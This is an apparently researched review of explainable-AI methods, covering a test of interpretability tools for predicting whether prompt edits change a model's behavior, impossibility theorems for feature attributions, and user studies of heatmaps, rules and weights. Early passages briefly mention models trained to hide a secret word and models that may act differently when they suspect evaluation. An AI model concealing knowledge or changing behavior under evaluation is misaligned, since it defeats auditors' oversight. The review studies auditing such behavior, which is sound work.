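No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's significantly worse. Changing the number of tool calls and the amount of output did not help Opus either. The test covered 1,294 proposed edits, so it would probably have detected a large benefit.

The tools changed some of the predictors' answers. The free-text descriptions led Opus to change its answer for 16 percent of the edits that mattered and 10 percent of those that did not. Most of these changes were toward "no effect", which made Opus more accurate on edits that did not matter and less accurate on those that did.

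In one misleading case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned toward the right answer.

Such descriptions usually mention both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not that one causes the other. The free-text descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that mattered. This may explain why the same kinds of tools have done better on planted behaviors. A secret word that a model has learned to hide can show up in its activations even if it never appears in the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior is often already visible in the prompt, but it is hard to recognize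 that it matters.

The researchers did not let the predictor make the edit and see the result, because that would have given it the answer. But anyone who can run the model can do this, and it is a simpler and more reliable way to answer such questions than any of the three tools. The researchers therefore see the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being evaluated.

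Internal tools might also suggest causes that an auditor would not have considered. The researchers tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a strange behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Two older Claude models, given only descriptions of the behaviors, included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts on each case. An auditor could have thought of these explanations without the tool, but would still have needed a way to tell which was right.

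## Limits on what an explanation can add

Editing an input and rerunning the model often answers a question about the model more directly than an explanation does. Two lines of theory, one on what feature attributions reveal about a model and one on how much any explanation can improve a decision, help explain why such simple alternatives do about as well as sophisticated methods.

### Complete and linear attributions

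Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods with two properties that people often regard as strengths. A method is complete if the scores φⱼ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for an input x and its average output over a set of reference inputs:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f

The second property, linearity, applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, such as f₁(income) + f₂(age). A method is linear if it gives income the same score in this model as in a model that consists of f₁ alone.

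Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties. SHAP typically uses the training data as its reference inputs, and integrated gradients uses a single reference input, such as a black image.

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a model's output. The applicant sees only the attribution scores and needs a rule for turning them into an answer. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any complete and linear method, and for any such rule:

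success on rising models + success on falling models ≤ 1

Each term is the rule's probability of giving the right answer for the model it handles worst. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0. No rule based on the scores alone can guarantee a sum above 1. The same limit applies to testing whether the output depends on a feature at all, such as whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

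### Three models with the same score

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature ranges from 0 to 4, the reference inputs are spread evenly over that range, and a person wants to know how the model behaves around 3. The only score that satisfies completeness is f(3) minus the average of f. Each model in the table follows straight lines between its outputs at 0, 2 and 4.

| Model | Outputs at 0, 2 and 4 | Average | Output at 3 | Score at 3 | Output at 3.1 |
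|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Valley | 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Flat | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

At 3, the first model's output is falling, the second's is rising and the third's is constant, but all three models get a score of 0. Evaluating each model at 3 and 3.1 is enough to tell them apart.

Two models can also have identical outputs when the feature is near 3 and get different scores. If the peak model's output started at 2 instead of 0 and stayed there until the feature reached 2, its output near 3 would not change, but its average would rise to 1.5 and its score would fall to −0.5.

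The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behavior near x, then change the model elsewhere until its average produces whatever score they choose. Linearity extends this to many features, because they can build the model as a sum of one-feature functions and adjust each one separately. They can therefore construct two models with identical scores, one rising near x and one falling. A rule based only on the scores must answer "rising" with the same probability p for both, so it is right with probability p on the rising model and 1 − p on the falling one.

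The scores in the example correctly measure how the output at 3 compares with the average. It is a mistake to read them as predictions of what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a study of clinical trials, which took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP calculates) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### From the worst case to trained networks

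The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so the scores could still be useful for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random. Under their assumptions about the reference inputs, the sign of the score does not match the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained neural networks on five tables and three collections of images. A program, not a person, applied a simple threshold to the scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. With SHAP and integrated gradients, the program did little better than guessing in almost every test. With plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, it did much better on some of the tables, but no method was much use on the images. However, the image tests were about single pixels,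 and people rarely need to know what one pixel does.

People can still learn something from a method that the theorem covers. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, for example, integrated gradients helped participants with the leaf task. They studied maps of one trained classifier, so they did not need a rule that works for every possible model.

### The cost of asking the model directly

Querying a model gives its output at the point a person asks about, while a complete attribution mixes the model's behavior there with its behavior far away. But the person has to ask a precise question, which means choosing the feature, the range over which it may change, and the size of the effect that matters.

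Suppose the output is 0 now, and a person wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ could raise it to ε or more. Assume that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the feature. If it reaches ε somewhere, it must then stay above 0 over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. A random query within the range hits that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so the probability that at least one of n queries finds the effect is:

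1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, each query has a 40 percent chance of success, and five queries find the effect 92 percent of the time. (The chance is lower if the stretch lies at the edge of the range.)

The number of queries needed grows rapidly if several features may have to change together. A query must then fall in the right range for every feature at once, so with ten features its chance of success drops from 0.4 to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Finding the effect 90 percent of the time takes about 22,000 queries with ten features and about 210 million with twenty. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that without further knowledge of the model's structure, no way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case.

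Changing one feature at a time takes far fewer model evaluations. Ten features with five queries each need only 50, though this misses effects that appear only when features change together. With the settings Bilodeau and colleagues used for tabular data, SHAP can take up to 50,000 evaluations to explain a single input.

A good explanation can help even people who can query the model freely, by suggesting which changes to try. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, a list of influential words made people's edits more effective, although everyone could already watch the model respond to each change.

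### Methods and models outside the theorem

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not both complete and linear. Nor does it cover Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to the difference in output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change in a feature matters. The gradient can fail for larger changes, as it did for the pixel whose effect had leveled off in the earlier saliency example. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for the less common version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features, but they have not proved one.

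Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the argument to more methods. They start with all the models a person considers possible and keep those that match the known output at x. They call an explanation informative if discarding the models that don't match it makes the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

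For example, the gradient and output at one point determine a straight-line model. But if the line has tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient may give only the slope of a wiggle and no information about the overall direction. By this definition, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. SHAP, and Anchor rules that have exceptions, are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

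These explanations can become informative when a person knows more about the model. A gradient is informative if the model's slope and curvature are limited, and SHAP is informative if the model is a shallow tree. A developer could also guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly around the input, which would make it informative for a wider range of models.

The definition is so strict that SHAP counts as uninformative even for a model that adds up one deep tree per feature, although SHAP correctly reports how far each tree's contribution to a given output is from that tree's average. Those numbers give too little information about the model's behavior on other inputs, which people have to predict in forward simulation. Trained models are usually more regular than the worst cases in these proofs, so people may learn more in practice than the theory guarantees.

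### The best possible decision

The second line of theory begins with a decision that someone has to make. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), Guo, Ustun and Hullman value an explanation by how much it improves that decision. Let s be the truth, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and a the person's decision. The payoff u(a, s) could be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The best average payoff that anyone can achieve with information V is:

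R(V) = average over v of max E[u(a, s) | V = v]

An ideal decision-maker who sees information v knows the probability of each possible true state given v and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. R(∅) is the best average payoff possible without information about the individual case.

A program calculates the explanation Z from the input X and the model's prediction Ŷ. An ideal decision-maker who has both gains nothing from seeing the result:

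R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An explanation can therefore help only people who do not make full use of the information they already have. For someone who would otherwise know nothing about the case, it could add at most R(X) − R(∅), a limit that is the same for every explanation method.

This result assumes that the decision-maker knows how inputs and predictions relate to the truth, so it doesn't carry over directly to a person trying to understand an unfamiliar model. If the "truth" is the model's output for a new input, an explanation can contain facts that the person's examples do not. LIME, for instance, queries the model on inputs the person has never seen. The bound by Zhong and colleagues fits this situation better because it measures what a tool adds to the answers already available.

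To find out what people are missing, Guo and colleagues collect their decisions A without the explanation and compare three quantities:

- information missing from people's decisions: R(X) − R(A)
- the part that the explanation itself supplies: R(A, Z) − R(A)
- the observed effect: people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

Suppose half of 100 hotel reviews are fake. Someone who gives the same answer every time gets 50 right, and an ideal reader of the full text gets 90. People get 60 right on their own, 30 fewer than the ideal reader. A display then highlights the word "my", which appears in 40 of the 50 fake reviews and 10 of the 50 genuine ones. Calling every highlighted review fake and the rest genuine gives 80 correct answers. If people's own mistakes are unrelated to the word "my", the display supplies enough information to close 20 points of the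 30-point gap.

If people then get 65 right with the display, they have gained only 5 of those 20 points. But if they had already been looking for "my", they would have gotten 80 right without the display and learned nothing new from the highlights.

### Fake hotel reviews and ordinary product reviews

Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to two earlier experiments. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to recognize fake hotel reviews with help from a linear classifier that was 87 percent accurate. Some participants saw only its prediction. Others also saw a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words, two similar reviews (one fake and one genuine), or a sham heatmap of randomly chosen words. Each group had 80 people. Guo and colleagues call the real heatmaps LIME explanations in their main text, but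 their appendix and the original paper describe them as the classifier's own weights.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. The control group saw the model's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw highlighted words or phrases. Some groups saw highlights supporting the predicted answer, and some saw highlights supporting each of the two answers. Others saw an adaptive version, which supported both answers when the model was unsure and only the predicted answer otherwise. LIME chose the highlights, except in one group where a person chose the adaptive highlights. Each group had about 100 people.

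The table shows how much each display changed the accuracy of people's decisions, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Display | Hotel reviews (points) | Book reviews (points) | Beer reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of weights | +10 (7 to 13) | | |
| Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) | | |
| Random heatmap (sham) | +7 (3 to 10) | | |
| Highlights for the predicted answer | | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
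| Highlights for both answers | | 0 (−1 to 1) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Adaptive highlights | | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Adaptive highlights chosen by a person | | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

On the hotel reviews, explanations had plenty of room to improve people's accuracy. People who saw no predictions were right 51 percent of the time, and those who saw only the predictions, 62 percent. Guo and colleagues estimate that the real heatmaps and the similar reviews each supplied roughly a quarter to two fifths of the information missing from people's decisions.

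But that information does not explain most of the improvement, because people gained 7 points from the random heatmaps. Lai and Tan found that even random highlights made people follow the classifier more often, which usually leads to better decisions when the classifier is 87 percent accurate. The real heatmaps increased agreement with the classifier further, from 73.4 to 78.7 percent, so their content seems to have had some effect.

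A one-sentence statement of the classifier's accuracy helped people about as much as the heatmap did. People who saw the prediction and a statement that the classifier was about 87 percent accurate got 74.6 percent right, compared with 72.5 percent for those who saw the prediction and the heatmap. Even when the statement falsely put the accuracy at 50 percent, people made significantly better decisions than those who saw only the prediction.

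On the product reviews, the explanations made almost no difference. All eight intervals lie between −3 and +2 points, so under the 5-point limit used earlier as an example, the explanations would count as practically equal to the plain confidence score. Accounting for differences between people in the beer study would widen its intervals only slightly.

Guo and colleagues estimate that nearly all the highlights added no information to people's own decisions about the product reviews. People can easily tell whether a review is positive by reading it. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted the failure, but they already knew the results when they did the analysis.

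The estimates of missing information are also approximate. Few texts occur more than once, so the program has to group similar reviews to estimate how often each kind is fake or positive. The participants read the full reviews, so they could in principle have exceeded the estimated ceiling. Both experiments also measured how well people and the classifier performed together, not how well people understood the classifier, because participants were asked to judge only the reviews.

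### Missing information and unused information

A small gain can mean that people failed to use the information in an explanation. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation that used a language model in place of human auditors. The simulated auditor decided whether another model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of that model's most active SAE units. Three descriptions contained nearly all the information needed for the best possible decision, but the auditor's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three descriptions and 4 points with five.

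In such a case, designers may not need to replace the explanation method. They could simplify the display, teach people how to read it or give them practice. Lai and Tan suggest tutorials, partly because their participants had so little basis for their judgments. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" and "I" in a fake practice review and just looked for the same words in the other reviews.

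Training people to read an explanation does little good if the explanation contains only what they already know. This was apparently true of the product reviews. In such cases, designers need to supply different information or show the model's confidence instead of an explanation.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates, for each case, how much the model's prediction could improve on the decisions people make alone. The method then divides that potential improvement among the features, as SHAP divides a prediction. The resulting chart highlights features that matter because people have not already taken them into account.

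In a crowdsourced experiment, people improved more on their unaided decisions when they saw this chart with an ordinary SHAP chart than when they saw the SHAP chart alone or no explanation. The researchers had to collect decisions from people working without help before they could make the new chart. Such a pilot study can also show whether people are missing information that an explanation could supply, before anyone builds one.

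## How people read and misread explanations

An explanation helps only if a person can get the right information out of it. The person has to read the display correctly, work out a rule, remember it and apply it to a new input, and they can go wrong at any step.

### How accurate a highlight has to be

Researchers who develop explanation methods usually try to make the explanations more correct, assuming that people will then understand the model better. In experiments by Colin and colleagues, correctness scores computed by software did not predict which saliency maps would help people, but the maps also differed in other ways, such as how speckled they looked. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by changing only correctness.

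The study's 200 participants saw curves made of 200 points. Each curve varied at random, with a peak or valley 30 points wide added somewhere. A simulated AI labeled curves with an added peak as Class A and those with an added valley as Class B. The random part of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to see which bump determined the label. The heatmap showed where to look but not which label was right, and outside knowledge couldn't help.

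Four groups saw heatmaps that overlapped the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. At 70 percent, for example, the highlight covered 21 points of the peak or valley and 9 points beside it. Participants predicted the labels of 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. They could see the heatmaps throughout. Random guessing would be right half the time.

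| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues found that people did significantly worse with 70 or 55 percent overlap than with 100 percent. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point gain. They found no significant drop from 70 to 55 percent and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

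They interpret this pattern as a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent overlap, below which further errors make little difference. But a steady decline would fit about as well, because accuracy fell by 7 points from 100 to 85 percent overlap and by 8 points from 85 to 70. At 70 percent, accuracy was so close to chance that it could hardly fall further.

Under either interpretation, a method can improve on a technical measure without helping anyone. A developer who raised the overlap from 55 to 70 percent could report a large gain in correctness, while users would still do little better than guessing. The percentages don't apply to real methods, because developers usually measure correctness by altering the input, and real errors may not resemble a sideways shift. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study does not show whether the poor heatmaps were just useless or drew people away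 from the right part of the curve.

Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 80 percent right, while many others stayed near 50 percent. With 70 or 55 percent overlap, nobody scored above 75 percent. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A small average gain in other studies could also come from a few people who learned a lot.

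Of the 23 high scorers, only 12 could describe the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned to recognize the right shapes without being able to put the rule into words. Some other participants, across all four groups, described only the heatmap, writing for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They had apparently not realized that they needed to look at the curve underneath.

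### Answers that a display does not contain

People also draw conclusions that a display can't support, as participants did with the highlighted concepts in the study by Sixt and colleagues. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) examined how this happens through interviews about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The nine participants had no training in machine learning, and each saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

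Participants generally understood what each display showed. But when the interviewer asked about something a display did not show, they rarely noticed that it was missing and answered from their own assumptions. All nine took the steepness or shape of a feature's curve as a sign of how much that feature had contributed to the current score. Seven assumed that the features changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four read the SHAP values as predictions of what would happen if a feature increased. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such values cannot reliably predict this.

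Seeing all three displays, which together contained every answer, did not reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to rely on a favorite display and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant ranked the features by their curves, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP chart, and concluded that reading the curves this way was valid.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot to correct such misreadings and tested it with 316 people. Participants used it while studying an explanation, but not during the test that followed.

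| Help while studying | SHAP chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot explains what the display cannot show | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot also supplies a display that answers the question | 76.0% | 72.0% |

The improvement is large, but the right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". Someone who always chose that answer would score 60 percent, more than either group without the chatbot scored. Part of the gain may therefore come from people becoming more willing to choose it. The test also measured whether people understood the explanation, and they could do that without being able to predict what the model would do.

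Making a display easier to read may not prevent this problem. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were more likely to read too much into the explanations they understood best. Counterfactuals were harder to understand, but they misled people less.

### Rules, weights and memory

Some formats are easy to use while they are on the screen but hard to remember. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared a decision tree with a table of weights, each summarizing a whole neural network that sorted either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The researchers called the network's two outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people would rely less on their knowledge of wine or mushrooms.

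A person using the tree answers a series of questions, such as whether the alcohol content is above 11 percent, until they reach an output. A person using the weights multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds the results, and a positive total means Type 2.

The 340 participants each made 40 predictions and then 40 edits, in which they changed one attribute to try to flip the network's output. (The paper gives a total of 27,600 trials, slightly more than the 27,200 this adds up to.) One group saw rules, one saw weights, and a hybrid group saw one or the other at random. The explanation was visible on some trials, and on others people had to work from memory.

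With rules, people predicted 78.7 percent of the mushroom outputs correctly when they could see the tree and 63.9 percent when they could not. For wines, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 percent. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

The better format depended on the task and the data. People made better predictions about mushrooms with rules than with weights when the explanation was visible (78.7 against 65.6 percent), but better predictions about wines with weights when they worked from memory (72.3 against 63.9 percent). They also edited wines more successfully with weights (43.6 against 26.8 percent), while the formats did not differ significantly for editing mushrooms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushrooms because their attributes combine less linearly and the tree was slightly smaller.

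The researchers conclude that people can internalize weights more easily than rules. But participants also saw the network's answer after every prediction, so they could have learned from the examples and made little use of the weights. No group worked without explanations throughout, so the study doesn't show how much either format helped. The researchers also excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, which suggests many people would find these formats difficult.

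### A model of the reader

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer simulation of a user, based partly on interviews with 24 students who thought aloud as they worked. The simulated user stores each weight, and each part of the tree, as a separate memory. The strength of a memory is:

activation = ln(Σ 1/√t) − mismatches + noise

Here t is the time since each earlier use, and mismatches is the number of ways the memory differs from what the user is trying to recall. The user can recall a memory only if its activation exceeds a threshold. If they used a weight 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the sum is 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.6, which gives an activation of about −0.5 before noise. A cutoff in the tree that they used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −2.3, so it is easier to forget.

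Following a tree from memory also requires recalling many facts. A path with three questions has ten, because the simulated user must recall the attribute, cutoff and next branch for each question, and then the output. If the user had a 90 percent chance of recalling each fact, the chance of recalling all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. By contrast, someone who forgets one of six weights can still add up the other five.

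With weights, the simulated user can either do approximate arithmetic or rely on a rough impression, such as that high alcohol points to Type 2. It chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

value = chance of being right − γ × time

The penalty for time, γ, varies from person to person. The simulation allows one second for each item the user reads and two seconds for each calculation. On wines, rough impressions were right 73.3 percent of the time and arithmetic only 48.1 percent, because the numbers were harder to work with. On mushrooms, arithmetic was right 62.7 percent of the time and rough impressions 52.8 percent. Rough impressions also depend less on exact recall, which may be why hiding the weights did so little harm.

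Editing is harder because people have to reason backward from the output they want. The simulated users often just repeated an earlier change. With rules, they did this on about 43 percent of trials, although it was the least successful strategy.

For predictions, the simulation's accuracy was typically within about 2 points of people's. But the researchers had fitted it to each participant's own answers, so a close match is not strong evidence that people used these strategies. The simulation plausibly explains why rules are hard to remember, but researchers still need to test it on people whose answers they did not use to build it.

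### Did the hybrid earn its added complexity?

The hybrid was probably not worth the extra effort of learning two formats. Seeing the explanation made no significant difference to the hybrid group's predictions, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues report no comparison in which this group significantly outperformed the others. In the simulation, hybrid users favored the tree even for wines because following it took about 9 seconds instead of 11, although rough impressions from the weights were slightly more accurate there.

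This hybrid alternated between formats, so participants could not compare them side by side. Hase and Bansal tested a composite that showed several explanations together, and it produced no clear gain either. In the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, adding detail within a format made no significant difference. People did about as well with two levels of questions as with three, and with three weights as with six.

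### What people already know

When a model is usually right, people's own knowledge can hide differences between explanation methods or even reverse their ranking.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested this with two networks that answer questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One was right about 75 percent of the time. The other followed a strange rule, choosing the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. The 123 participants predicted which words a network would select, and after each prediction they saw its real answer. Some participants saw the passage with the ten most important words highlighted, as ranked by either the plain gradient or integrated gradients, and others saw no highlights.

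| Highlights | Mostly accurate network | Strange-rule network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradient | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without highlights, people correctly predicted the accurate network's answer almost three times as often as the strange network's. When predicting the strange network, they chose the true answer 48 percent of the time, even though the network rarely did. A study that used only the accurate network would have favored integrated gradients, but with the strange network the plain gradient was significantly better, by 11 points.

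The gains over no highlights are probably inflated, because participants saw highlights on the passages they were tested on, and the highlighted words could include the network's answer. Hase and Bansal's rule against testing people on explained items is meant to prevent this. González and colleagues argue that without highlights during the test, the task would be too hard to learn and people would fall back on their own beliefs.

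In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two networks and chose the one they expected to perform better. When the weaker network followed the strange rule, people were right 95 percent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 percent with the plain gradient, not a significant difference. When the weaker network was an ordinary but less accurate one, they were right 52 percent of the time with integrated gradients and 85 percent with the plain gradient. The early test of LIME on messages about Christianity and atheism resembled the first, easier comparison, because one of its classifiers was obviously flawed.

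Researchers can reduce the influence of prior knowledge by balancing the test items or by using unfamiliar material, such as invented animals or abstract curves. This makes it easier to see what an explanation adds, but people who use explanations at work usually know something about the subject. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that researchers should consider people's intuitions when predicting whether an explanation will help. The researchers expected people to agree with a model more often when its highlighted features matched their intuitions. This could help people when the model is right but mislead them when it is wrong.

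### When ratings reflect performance

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how much they learned from it. Hase and Bansal's participants gave the composite the second-highest average rating for both text and tables, although it did not clearly improve their predictions. For text, Hase and Bansal estimate that when a rating rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, the chance of a correct prediction changes by between −3 and +5 percentage points, and the estimate for tables is almost the same. In the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, even the informative messages did not get significantly higher ratings than sham messages or no messages.

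*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which people's ratings of a system's explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. Higher ratings are therefore weak evidence that a new method improves understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), supplementing charts with explanations written by a language model raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. These ratings do not show whether people understood the charts or the models any better.

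The experiment by Baer and colleagues suggests that ratings may be more informative when the explanation is good. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the question. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. People also overestimated what they had learned from poor heatmaps. About 40 percent of people whose heatmaps had 70 or 55 percent overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those shown fully correct heatmaps.

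The difference in correlations is tentative because each group had only about 50 people, so a measured correlation of 0.3 could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. In the two groups with the poorest heatmaps, most of the variation in scores was probably luck. Guessing on 20 questions produces a standard deviation of 11 points, and theirs was about 13, so there was little real variation for ratings to reflect. The group with 85 percent overlap provides better evidence because its scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Most of its ratings were still unrelated to accuracy.

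Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's confidence predicted their accuracy better with natural exemplars than with synthetic images. People may be able to judge their own understanding only when an explanation gives them enough information. If so, researchers can't use confidence ratings to find out whether an explanation is good, because the ratings are informative only for good explanations.
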